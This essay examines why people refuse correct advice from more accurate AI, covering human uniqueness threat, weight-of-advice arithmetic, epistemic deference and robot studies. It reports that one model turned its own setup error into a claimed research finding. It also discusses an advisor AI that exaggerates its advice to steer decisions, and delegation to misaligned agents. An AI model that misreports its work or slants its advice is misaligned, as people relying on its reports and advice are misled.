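# Threats to human uniqueness and the refusal of correct advice from more capable AI

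## What it means to defer to an AI advisor and to feel human uniqueness threatened

AI systems now give advice on matters where they are more accurate than the people they advise, but people do not always take it. One reason social psychologists have proposed is that people discount the machine to protect their belief that humans are special. Human uniqueness threat is the perception that machines weaken what sets humans apart, either by becoming like people or by surpassing them. Much of the early experimental work on this threat concerned robots, and research on how it affects people's use of advice is more recent.

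Suppose a bank employs a reviewer to approve changes to its payment software, and an AI system checks the same changes. The system flags one change as unsafe, but the reviewer has read the code twice and found nothing wrong. In the past year she and the system disagreed 200 times on points that later testing settled, and the system was right 150 times. She knows this record but approves the change anyway, and the flaw turns out to be real. She may have had a respectable reason, but she may also have disliked the idea of a machine reading code better than a person can and looked for reasons to think it doesn't.

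The hypothesis behind that less flattering explanation has four steps. The AI appears humanlike or superior, and the person feels that human standing is threatened. The person then responds defensively, for instance by judging the AI less able than the evidence shows (competence denial), and refuses its correct advice.

In *Defending Human Identity*, Wang (2026) reported ten studies that cover most of this sequence. People who saw human-AI relations as zero-sum, with one side gaining at the other's expense, perceived a greater threat to human identity. They responded with defenses such as competence denial and became more averse to AI. The effect was larger when the AI was superior. Wang describes the outcome as aversion and resistance to adoption, which is broader than refusing a particular piece of correct advice.

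People can feel threatened by a machine and still cooperate with it. In a dissertation at the University of Würzburg, Grundke had people work with a machine that did job-relevant tasks better than humans. In a laboratory, 104 participants worked with the small humanoid robot NAO, and another 589 worked online with a simulated AI. As Grundke expected, they felt their status threatened. Unexpectedly, the more threatened they felt, the more willing they were to interact with the machine. Evidence that people feel threatened by a machine is therefore not, by itself, evidence that they will refuse its advice.

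### Trust, willingness, reliance and deference

The bank could use three methods to assess how its reviewer responds to the AI tool, and the results may differ. A questionnaire would measure her trust, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Asking whether she wanted the tool on her next project would show her stated willingness to use AI. Her log of approvals would show her reliance, which is whether she acts on the advice, regardless of how much she says she trusts its source.

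Deference is a narrower form of reliance in which a person adopts an advisor's judgment in place of their own because they think the advisor is more likely to be right. If the reviewer blocks the change only because her manager disciplines people who overrule the system, she is relying on the system but not deferring to it.

People can rely more on an advisor they trust less. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students distrusted AI but used it constantly, because it was available at two in the morning and nobody was watching. They avoided asking teaching assistants, whom they trusted, for fear of looking incompetent. Eight students' accounts of their own habits are enough to show that this pattern exists, but they are weak evidence of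 how common it is.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the stricter notion of appropriate reliance, which means telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. They argue that measures of trust don't capture it. Agreement with the AI doesn't capture it either, because someone who accepts every output of a very accurate system will make good decisions without ever telling right from wrong. Agreement also doesn't show whether the advice influenced someone who already held the same view. To measure that influence, experimenters record a person's answer before and after the advice. For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

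Research on human uniqueness relies heavily on softer measures, such as willingness to use AI. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025), for example, reports that people with a stronger belief in human uniqueness were less willing to use generative AI, although emotional reactions to contact with it mattered more. This finding does not establish what the same people would do if AI gave them a correct answer when they were close to a deadline.

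There is also the matter of when a refusal counts as a mistake. Philosophers who study expertise have a track-record argument for complete deference: if an authority reliably outperforms you, mixing your own reasons with its verdict will tend to make you less accurate, so you should replace them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects the replacement. On Lange's view an AI's output should carry great weight among a person's reasons without erasing the others, and the person should defer by default unless one of four conditions holds:

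- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
- evidence points to systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees;
- the person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A reviewer who knows about last week's change to the bank's network, which the system could not see, meets the last of Lange's four conditions. Refusing advice out of discomfort at losing to a machine doesn't meet any of them. The conditions are therefore a workable way to distinguish justified refusal from biased refusal, provided the experimenter can find out the person's actual reason, since people who feel threatened may well cite one of the four instead.

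### How machines became an outgroup

Intergroup threat theory, the main theory behind the threat link, was developed to explain relations between human groups. It is associated mainly with the psychologists Walter Stephan and Cookie White Stephan. According to the theory, people may perceive two kinds of threat to their own group (the ingroup) from a group they don't belong to (an outgroup). Realistic threats concern tangible harm, and symbolic threats concern the group's values, beliefs and identity.

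Stephan and Stephan (2016), in *Intergroup Threats*, argue that either sort of threat can produce fear, anger, hostile attitudes and discrimination. They add that threat can activate cognitive biases and make thinking less effective, which matters most for advice because the reviewer has to weigh evidence. They also acknowledge that threat sometimes leads to friendly contact and productive attempts to resolve a conflict. Most of the research they draw on comes from Western countries.

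Social identity theory, an older account of why people care about group boundaries, provided the link from ethnic groups to machines. People draw part of their self-understanding from the groups they belong to, and they want those groups to differ from others and compare well with them. The psychologist Monin, who worked with a colleague, Santoro, recalled thinking, "Maybe AI is a new reference group," according to Stanford's business school. The idea seemed plausible because people attribute human-like traits to AI.

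Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, proposed that people may perceive robots as a non-living outgroup. They adapted questionnaires about ethnic and national groups to measure perceived threat from robots. Five items measured realistic threat, with statements about lost jobs and physical safety. Another five measured threat to identity, including "Technological advancements in the area of robotics are threatening to human uniqueness." Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, later studied how robots' apparent autonomy affects both kinds of threat.

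A risk of rewriting a questionnaire in this way is that people can agree that robots threaten human uniqueness without ordinarily thinking of robots as a "them", much as they might agree that television threatens conversation. Scores for identity threat also correlated at 0.65 with scores for realistic threat, which covers jobs and safety, in the 2016 experiment. People with higher scores on either measure tended to support robotics research less, and this correlation was stronger for realistic threat (−0.45) than for identity threat (−0.30). A study that measures only identity threat may therefore also be measuring a good deal of worry about jobs.

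The type of threat can also matter for generative AI. In *When the Source Is Artificial*, Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) showed 138 people a short video, attributed either to AI or to a human, then asked about their feelings and their intentions to use AI tools. The AI label raised negative emotions whether or not the video contained errors. The only reliable path from the label to weaker intentions ran through negative emotions and intergroup anxiety (apprehension about dealing with an outgroup), not through identity threat or realistic threat. The sample was small, and because participants answered all the questions in one sitting, the order in which these reactions arose is uncertain. Still, the result counts against assuming that all unease about AI is unease about human uniqueness.

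### Likeness and superiority

Human uniqueness threat takes two forms with different triggers. Distinctiveness threat arises when machines seem so like humans that the boundary between them blurs. *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, by Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, derives the idea from research on human groups, where too much similarity between "us" and "them" makes it harder to say what is special about us, and people respond by stressing the differences. The clearest case is an android that passes for a person. The paper compares it to an impostor, who claims membership of a group without meeting the criteria and so dilutes what membership means.

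Superiority threat comes from being outperformed at something only humans could once do. The AI doesn't have to resemble a person. A program with no face or voice can win at Go, and a very lifelike android may be unable to do anything useful. The system at the bank would probably provoke mainly superiority threat, though it might also provoke some of the other kind if it explained its findings in fluent, chatty English.

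Researchers do not use these labels consistently. *Intergroup Threat and Outgroup Attitudes* (Riek, Mania and Gaertner, 2006), a review of work on human groups, lists distinctiveness threat separately from symbolic threat. It also lists "group esteem threat", which is probably the earlier concept closest to superiority threat. *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (Cha, Baek and colleagues, 2020) studied reactions to an AI's defeat of a human Go champion and described what people lost as distinctiveness, although this was a plain case of being outperformed.

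The difference between distinctiveness threat and superiority threat could determine whether people who feel threatened refuse advice. A research project at Hong Kong Baptist University, scheduled to run through 2025 and 2026, proposes that distinctiveness threat is more emotional and leads to anxiety, discomfort and prejudice against AI. It proposes that superiority threat is more cognitive and motivates people to excel at something else, such as acting morally. The reviewer might then accept the machine's verdict and give money to charity. If so, superiority threat, which an accurate advisor is most likely to provoke, would be less likely to make people refuse its advice. These are predictions from a project description, however, and Wang's finding that AI superiority strengthens aversion suggests the opposite.

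People can refuse an AI's advice because they feel that AI threatens the uniqueness of humans as a group, or because they worry that it will overlook what is special about their own case, which is called uniqueness neglect. A patient who fears that a diagnostic program will treat her like an average patient is thinking about herself and may have no view about humankind. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two concerns in *A Three-Dimensional Motivational Theory of Algorithm Aversion*, although they suspect that the group concern is the deeper cause.

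Professional identity threat is the perception that AI lowers the standing of one's occupation or expertise. A reviewer who loses 150 of 200 disagreements with an AI is defending her profession if she would be just as annoyed to lose them to a cheaper contractor abroad. Her annoyance then has little to do with the AI being a machine. An experiment that records only whether she refuses the AI's advice cannot distinguish this motive from a perceived threat to human uniqueness.

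### From Turing's objection to Morewedge's proposal

Alan Turing described the sense of threat to human uniqueness before machines had done much to provoke it. Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game as a test for thinking machines and went through the objections he expected. One, which he called "heads in the sand", was that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot think. Turing thought that people seldom said this so openly, but that it affected most of those who considered the question, because they like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation and would most like that superiority to be necessary.

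Turing thought the argument too slight to need refuting and suggested consolation instead. He had described people letting a wish settle a question of fact, which is close to what psychologists now study as competence denial. He also guessed that intellectual people would be most prone to it, because they value the power of thinking more highly than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it. Many people who check an AI's reasoning for a living would fit that description. However, Turing was writing about whether machines could think, and he did not discuss taking their advice.

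Research on advice long had other explanations for why people reject algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave that name to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, and traced it largely to how people react to an algorithm's mistakes. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake, and they avoided the algorithm even after watching it outperform the human. This explanation does not involve human identity, and it differs from superiority threat, which would lead people to reject an algorithm for performing well.

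Morewedge (2022), in *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion*, attributed people's preference for humans over algorithms, which sometimes leaves them worse off, to biased evaluations of themselves and other humans rather than a general dislike of algorithms. Morewedge proposed that this bias operates in a narrower set of domains, where identity is threatened and the criteria for a good answer are ambiguous.

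Ambiguity makes the bias easier to sustain. A person who wants to believe that humans are better judges of character or prose can usually find a standard by which they are, but nobody can believe for long that humans are better at long division. The same ambiguity makes the proposal hard to test. The bank's reviewer eventually learns whether the flaw was real, but an editor who prefers her own choice of short story to the AI's may never find out who was right. Morewedge would expect the preference for human judgment to be strongest in cases like hers, where an experimenter will also have the most trouble showing that the rejected advice was correct.

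## How much weight a more accurate advisor deserves

A person who ignores an AI's advice makes a mistake only if moving her answer toward it could be expected to make her more accurate. To measure the mistake, researchers need to know how far she moved and how far she should have moved. Both are easiest to determine when the advice is a number.

Most experiments of this kind use a setup that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. One person, the judge, estimates some quantity, then sees an advisor's estimate and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is

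weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an analyst at the bank expects 100 fraudulent payments next week. An AI tool predicts 160, and she revises her estimate to 115. She has moved 15 of the 60 payments that separated her estimate from the tool's, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the tool had predicted 102 and she had settled on 104, the weight would be 2, although she hardly changed her mind.

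The average weight people give advice can also mislead. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, report that in four earlier experiments judges chose either their own estimate or the advisor's in close to half the cases, took the midpoint in about a fifth, and used some other weighting in the rest. An average weight of 0.4 could therefore come from a group in which everyone moves two-fifths of the way toward the advice, or from one in which four people in ten adopt it and six ignore it. If a threat to human uniqueness makes some people refuse advice outright, the average may make everyone look mildly cautious.

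### The best weight

Suppose that the analyst and the tool are both unbiased, so that over many weeks neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. Let H be the standard deviation of her errors, which is roughly their typical size, and A the standard deviation of the tool's. If she gives the advice a weight w, her expected squared error is

(1 − w)²H² + w²A²

This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, that is, where −2(1 − w)H² + 2wA² = 0. Solving for w gives

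best weight = H² / (H² + A²)

or the human's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If her typical error is 20 and the tool's is 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8. The table gives the expected squared error at several weights, both for independent errors and for errors with a correlation of 0.5.

| Weight on the AI's advice | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
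| 0 (ignore it) | 400 | 400 |
| 0.25 | 231 | 269 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 175 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 112 |
| 1 (full deference) | 100 | 100 |

If the errors are independent, the analyst who moves a quarter of the way toward the advisor's estimate has nearly three times the expected squared error of one who uses the best weight. Full deference does much better, with an expected squared error of 100 against 80 for the best weight. Including her own estimate improves on full deference only if she gives it a weight below 0.4, leaving more than 0.6 for the advisor.

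Bednarik and Schultze also calculated what happens when judges misjudge their ability relative to the advisor's. If the analyst overrates herself by a factor of three, measured in variances, she gives the tool a weight of 0.57 and her expected squared error is 106, barely worse than with full deference. To give the tool a weight of 0.25, she would have to treat its variance as three times her own when it is really a quarter of hers, a twelvefold misjudgment. Ordinary caution about the tool can hardly explain a weight that low.

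The picture changes when the two tend to make the same mistakes, as they might if the analyst and the tool both work from last year's fraud reports. With a correlation r between their errors, the best weight becomes

best weight = (H² − rHA) / (H² + A² − 2rHA)

With typical errors of 20 for her and 10 for the tool, the weight on the tool's estimate reaches 1 when r is 0.5. At that point her error is the tool's error plus unrelated noise, so her estimate adds nothing useful to the tool's. Above 0.5 the formula gives a weight greater than 1, which would mean moving past the tool's estimate, away from her own. If she keeps to answers between the two estimates, she should adopt the tool's. In general the threshold is A/H, so the more accurate the AI is relative to the human, the lower the r at which the human's estimate becomes redundant.

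The best weight to give an independent advisor who is only as accurate as oneself is 50%, and people usually give advice less than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) combined 129 independent datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality.

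A low weight on AI advice therefore does not by itself show that people feel threatened by machines. It is more useful to compare it with the weight the same people give a human advisor with the same record. People also do not always discount AI heavily. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, ran an online forecasting game with 69 participants. When participants saw recommendations from two AI sources, they put only about a third of the weight on their own first forecast.

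General caution about advice may also make sense outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that participants in such experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but points out that the same people live in a world where too much trust can turn out very badly. This could explain why people discount advisors in general, but not why they would discount a machine more than an equally accurate stranger.

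Many decisions leave no room for a compromise between two numbers. The bank's reviewer has to approve a change or block it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for accuracy in such cases, which adds together the cases where:

- the human and the AI are both right;
- the human is right, the AI is wrong and the human rejects its advice;
- the human is wrong, the AI is right and the human takes its advice.

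Had the reviewer deferred in all 200 of her disagreements with the system, she would have been right 150 times. Suppose instead that she had recognised every one of the system's 50 mistakes. She would still have had to accept more than 100 of its 150 correct verdicts to do better than that. Put another way, overruling the system improves her accuracy only if she is right more than half the times she does it, and if she overruled it at random she would be right a quarter of the time. (This counts both kinds of mistake as equally costly, which at a bank they may not be.)

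### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who has an authority's view should still give any weight to her own reasons. According to preemptionism, which Lange associates with Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, the authority's view replaces her reasons. According to the total evidence view, which Lange defends for AI, she should add the authority's view to her own reasons.

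The case for preemptionism is the track-record argument that mixing in one's own view reduces accuracy. The arithmetic supports this for an analyst who gives the tool a weight of 0.25 or 0.5, but not for one who gives it 0.8. If her errors correlate with the tool's at 0.5 or more, she loses nothing by dropping her own view. The dispute therefore depends partly on two factual questions, whether a person's reasons contain anything that the authority's verdict doesn't already reflect and whether she can tell how much they are worth. Bailey and colleagues' averages suggest that people are not good at judging the latter, and someone who habitually moves a third of the way toward the advice would often do better as a preemptionist.

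Lange raises three objections to preemptionism, each of which he thinks is more serious for AI than for human authorities.

The first objection is that authorities are fallible and can miss something that a non-expert knows. Because AI systems are opaque and have impressive records, users may assume that the AI has already taken their reasons into account. A preemptionist can reply that the record already includes the cases in which the AI missed something. This is a good reply unless the reviewer has a particular fact in mind, such as a change to the network that the system had no data on. The general record is then much less informative about the case in front of her.

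Lange also worries about entrenchment. People in a community with bad authorities can find it hard to notice the problem, and an AI gives fewer clues than a human expert because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. This is an objection to trusting a record that nobody checks, so it has less force at the bank, where later testing shows who was right.

His remaining objection is that deferring can leave a person with a conclusion she doesn't understand, as when a doctor drops her own reasoning for a program's unexplained diagnosis. That loss is real, but it doesn't make her less accurate, at least in the short run. Over the years it could, because doctors who stop reasoning about cases may lose the ability to catch the program's mistakes. Lange counts preventing this kind of atrophy among the advantages of the total evidence view.

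For a yes-or-no question, the two views usually lead to the same act. A reviewer who adds the system's verdict to her own reasons will still usually block the change, because the verdict outweighs her reading of the code. The views differ when she has unusually strong reasons of her own, because she may use them on the total evidence view but must set them aside on the preemptionist one.

### Believing an advisor and handing over the decision

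The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an extreme form of deference, the principle of epistemic deference. According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, the beliefs of a superintelligence are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity "should defer to it whenever feasible." This heuristic assumes that the system's beliefs really are more likely to be true, which is the hardest thing to establish about any actual system. The principle also applies only to beliefs, so someone could accept everything a superintelligence said about the world and still refuse to let it decide what to do.

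In an example from *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026), Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gains 2 on average. Bob knows more than she does because he has learned one value that is not in the box. But he is equally likely to value the contents of an opened box at 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should not let Bob decide, even though he knows more.

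She should still listen to Bob but make the choice herself. If he honestly tells her which value he has ruled out and she chooses, her average gain rises to 2.33. If he chooses by his own values, it falls to about 1.92.

Herrmann and colleagues generalise the point in a theorem about when a person should be willing to let an agent make every decision in a wide range. Under their assumptions, this is rational only if learning exactly what the agent believes and wants would lead the person to share its preferences among the available acts. In practice, that requires near-perfect alignment between the agent's values and the person's. The theorem assumes that both parties maximise expected utility and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. Herrmann and colleagues argue that messier real systems would make the problem harder.

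Handing over a single kind of decision requires much less. In another of their examples, a person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and must accept or refuse a bet on it. Her forecaster gives either a 60% or a 40% chance, and she knows he is far too cautious, because it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%. She disagrees with his probabilities, and at some odds she would bet differently from him after hearing them. Even so, whatever the odds, letting him decide never leaves her worse off on average than deciding without his forecast.

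A reviewer who refuses to let an AI run the bank's whole payment system may therefore be rational, however accurate the AI is. But the theorem does not justify disbelieving the AI about a flaw in one piece of code, unless she has reason to think it slants its reports.

An advisor may shade its advice even without bad intentions. Liu and Sinchaisri model an advisor that wants the final decision to land on a target and knows how much weight the other person will give its advice. Such an advisor does best by exaggerating. If the analyst starts at 100 and always moves a quarter of the way toward the advice, a tool meant to bring her to 160 would have to predict 340. Once she noticed this, she would be right to discount its numbers, even though her own stubbornness had made the exaggeration worthwhile. The best-weight formula applies only to an advisor that reports its honest estimate.

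### Knowing that the advisor is better at this task

The formula also assumes that both error sizes are known. In practice a person has to infer them, and an AI's accuracy can vary widely from one task to the next. Suppose the analyst's tool has a typical error of 10 on card fraud but 40 on a new kind of transfer, while her own error is 20 on both. For the new transfers the best weight is 0.2, so a weight of 0.25, which was far too low for card fraud, is almost ideal. If she keeps using 0.8, her expected squared error is 1,040, compared with 400 if she ignores the tool.

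Leading AI models perform unevenly across tasks, so a high overall benchmark score is weak evidence that a model is better than an experienced employee at a particular job. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that merges many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

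In an earlier round with slightly older models, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1, however, made basic charts well enough that Epoch dropped the task from the evaluation and now partly automates it. Someone at Epoch would be right to accept the AI's chart but question its interpretation of an experiment.

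Overall rankings don't show which model to trust for a particular job either. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's index but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall across eleven fields but was weak at software engineering. A bank that used overall scores to choose a model for checking code could pick the wrong one.

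Weak spots can be hard to see from the output. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the result and thought it would have taken people months. But the first version was joyless, and the model wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

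Lange concludes that few current systems easily qualify as authorities in his sense. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in a defined domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when the usual reasons for deferring to it fail. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close.

The reviewer is better placed than most people because she has a record of disagreements on her own kind of work. The system was right in 150 of the 200 cases, which is far too lopsided to be luck. But suppose only 12 of those cases involved the login code she is now checking, and the system was right in 6 of them. Those 12 cases are consistent with the system being right anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths of the time on such code, so she has to decide how much of the wider record carries over.

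Every case is unusual in some respect, so a reviewer who dislikes the machine can keep narrowing the category of relevant cases until hardly any record is left. Lange's condition about questions outside the system's proven domain is a good reason for doubt, but it is also a convenient excuse. One way to tell which it is would be to ask whether she would narrow the category in the same way for a human colleague who had won 150 of 200 disagreements with her. It also helps if she has to say which kinds of code the record covers before she sees the system's verdict.

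### Whether self-image can be a reason for disbelief

Suppose the reviewer has no doubts of this kind but would feel diminished if the machine turned out to be right. Lange's four conditions for withholding deference all concern whether the advice is likely to be true, not how it feels to defer. Her discomfort is not evidence about whether the code contains the flaw. Turing's "heads in the sand" objection has the same problem, because dread of thinking machines is not evidence about whether machines can think.

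The calculation already includes her skill at reading code, which is the reason she won 50 of the 200 disagreements. She might answer that her self-image as a good reader of code is more than vanity because it comes from having found a lot of flaws, but adding it to the calculation would count the same evidence twice.

Some philosophers accept practical reasons for belief. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain. Perhaps a reviewer who believes in her own judgment is happier and works better. But people usually can't believe something just because it would be good for them. She would have to find something that looked like evidence against the system, which would mean misreading the evidence to protect her feelings. She would also be the one who benefits, while the flaw would harm the bank's customers.

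Self-image can still be a good reason for doing things. A chess player may analyse her games without a computer because she takes pride in working them out, but that pride gives her no reason to doubt the computer's verdict. The reviewer may also want to read the code herself before seeing what the system found, and her employer may want that too, to keep her skills sharp. If she then learns that the system flagged a flaw she missed, she can resent it and still block the change.

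## What makes a machine threatening: likeness to people and superior ability

Discomfort at losing to a machine may bias a reviewer's judgment, so it matters which machines cause it. Psychologists have mostly studied machines that look human, and less often machines that outperform people. In a typical experiment, participants see a photograph, video or short description of a robot and say how threatening it seems. These experiments don't involve giving or taking advice, so they test only the first part of the hypothesis, that a humanlike or superior machine makes people feel that human standing is at risk.

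### Robots that look like people

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to machines as the machines grow more humanlike, until a very close but imperfect likeness repels them. He called this dip the uncanny valley. Researchers have offered many explanations for it. Ferrari and colleagues tested whether distinctiveness threat could be one, meaning that androids unsettle people because they blur the line between humans and machines.

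The study used photographs of nine robots. Three were plainly mechanical, including a snake-like robot and a four-legged explorer from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Three were humanoids, with a human body shape but obvious machinery. Three were androids, which closely copy the human body, including a replica of the novelist Philip K. Dick. In a pilot study, 24 people rated on a seven-point scale how much each robot resembled a human figure. The androids averaged 6.5, the humanoids 3.8 and the mechanical robots 1.1.

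In the first of two studies, 182 people each saw one of three types of robot and rated how much damage it could do to humans as a group and to human identity. They expected the most damage from androids and the least from mechanical robots. Participants also rated how far the robots had minds and human traits, but only the robots' appearance accounted for the difference in perceived damage. In the second study, each participant saw all three types and also rated how much each one undermined the distinction between humans and machines. Participants thought androids undermined it most, and this perception accounted for the greater damage they expected from androids. In an exploratory analysis, people who held humanity in higher esteem reacted no differently from others. This is somewhat at odds with the theory that people react this way to defend their group, since those who value the group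 most should feel most threatened.

Four years later, Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020) repeated the work in three studies, reported in *I, Robot*. Their participants were students, mostly women of about 19, who each rated 12 robots on seven-point scales.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Androids | Humanoids | Mechanical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (55 people): blurs the boundary | 5.76 | 2.87 | 1.89 |
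| Study 1: could damage humans and their identity | 4.12 | 2.56 | 2.02 |
| Study 2 (60 people): blurs the boundary | 5.14 | 2.36 | 1.38 |
| Study 2: could damage humans and their identity | 4.03 | 2.60 | 1.97 |
| Study 3 (67 people): blurs the boundary | 5.32 | 2.07 | 1.64 |
| Study 3: could damage humans and their identity | 4.57 | 2.60 | 2.11 |

Most of the increase comes between humanoids and androids. A robot with a head, arms and legs worried people only slightly more than one without them. Androids were the most threatening robots, but their damage ratings were still close to 4, the middle of the scale, so the average student neither agreed nor disagreed that androids could harm humanity.

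Both teams used statistical mediation to connect appearance with perceived damage. This method estimates how much of a difference in one rating goes together with a difference in another. In Müller and colleagues' Study 1, students rated the damage from androids 2.10 points higher than the damage from mechanical robots. That difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for how far each robot blurred the boundary between humans and machines.

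This is weaker evidence of a cause than it may seem, because the same people gave all the ratings in one sitting and some of the questions overlap. For example, participants rated their agreement that they could easily mistake the robot for a real person (an appearance item) and that it made them wonder how robots and humans differ (a boundary item). Anyone who agrees with the first will probably agree with the second, whether or not they feel threatened. The connection between a blurred boundary and expected damage is more informative, because a person could easily see one without the other.

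In the two larger studies, Müller and colleagues also asked participants how capable each robot seemed of agency, such as thought and self-control, and of experience, such as anger and joy. If a humanlike mind blurs the boundary as a humanlike face does, these ratings should have helped explain why androids scored so high. They did in one of six comparisons in Study 2 and three of six in Study 3. In Study 3, androids scored 3.68 points above mechanical robots for blurring the boundary. When Müller and colleagues analysed each factor separately, appearance accounted for the whole gap, experience for 0.89 points and agency for 0.54. They acknowledge that their samples may have been too small to detect weak effects of mind, and that participants may have struggled to imagine a photographed robot thinking or feeling.

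### Machines that seem to have minds

People found a robot eerier when a written description said it could think and feel. In *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) introduced participants to a robot called Ellix. Half read that Ellix was a simple tool that followed human instructions, and half read that complex AI enabled it to think and feel. Everyone then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt. Among 391 German speakers, the robot described as thinking and feeling averaged 3.38 out of 7 for eeriness, and the tool averaged 1.91. Among 617 Americans, the averages were 3.78 and 2.40. These differences are large (0.98 and 0.74 standard deviations), but even the higher averages were below the middle of the scale.

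Psychologists call this reaction the "uncanny valley of mind". The experiments that found it differ in two ways from those that found that appearance matters and mind does not, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Müller and colleagues had students guess at a robot's mind from a picture, whereas Grundke and colleagues told people that the robot had one. The experiments also measured different reactions, and a robot can unsettle someone without making her think that it endangers human identity.

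Because Ellix had either both thoughts and feelings or neither, these experiments cannot show which of the two made people uneasy. Giger, Piçarra and colleagues (2024), in *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale*, review earlier experiments that tested the two separately. People were more uneasy about machines that could feel than about machines that could only plan and act. The bank's code-checking system would be the second kind, unless its designers gave it a personality.

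In Grundke and colleagues' American sample, people's existing opinions of robots explained 28% of the variation in eeriness, while whether the robot had a mind explained 12%. Having a mind made Ellix 1.10 points eerier to people with relatively favourable attitudes to robots and 1.63 points eerier to people with unfavourable ones. The gap was also smaller among technology enthusiasts (1.00) than among people who were less keen on technology (1.67). Strong monotheistic belief did not widen the gap in either sample, although religious people might be expected to object most to a machine with a mind, since many religions give humans a special place in creation.

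People may also feel threatened by a capable machine for reasons more immediate than the status of humankind. *Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) reports a study in which 125 people met a virtual reality agent that they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Their control over the situation and their attitudes about human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt. People who felt more threatened also disliked the system more. These results are correlations, so they do not establish what caused the feeling, but they suggest that measuring only concern about uniqueness will miss part of the threat people feel.

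A machine's autonomy could raise both worries. According to Giger and colleagues, participants in the experiment by Złotowski and colleagues reported more threat to human identity when told that the robots in a video could accept or reject human commands than when told that the robots had no autonomy. The system at the bank only recommends, and the reviewer decides. If it could block a change to the payment software by itself, she might find it more threatening, even if it were no more accurate.

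### How researchers measure belief in human uniqueness

Several of these experiments rely on questionnaires about human uniqueness, but some of those questionnaires measure a fear and others a belief. Giger and colleagues wanted to measure a belief, namely how much humanity people are willing to concede to a robot. They developed their scale in seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants. People rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with five statements that begin "Even if ultrasophisticated, a robot will" and continue along these lines:

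- never feel human emotions;
- never use language as humans do;
- always be a mechanical imitation of a human;
- never be conscious;
- never be moral.

Giger and colleagues dropped a sixth statement, that a robot will never count as a human being, because the scale fitted the data better without it. Most people hold the belief to some degree; in a sample of 330, the original six statements averaged 5.1. Participants were least certain about the statement on language, which averaged 4.3. Women scored higher than men on the final scale (5.2 against 4.6).

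In another sample, of 187 people, those who held the belief more strongly tended to have more negative attitudes towards robots with human traits (a correlation of 0.50) and, to a lesser extent, towards interacting with robots (0.34). They also tended to be less interested in science fiction and slightly more religious. Sixty people then reported their feelings after watching a video of either an android or a mechanical robot. Stronger belief was associated with more fear, anger and similar feelings towards the android (0.49), but not reliably towards the mechanical robot (0.15). Only 30 people watched each robot, so the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance, though it would fit with the belief mattering mainly when a machine looks human.

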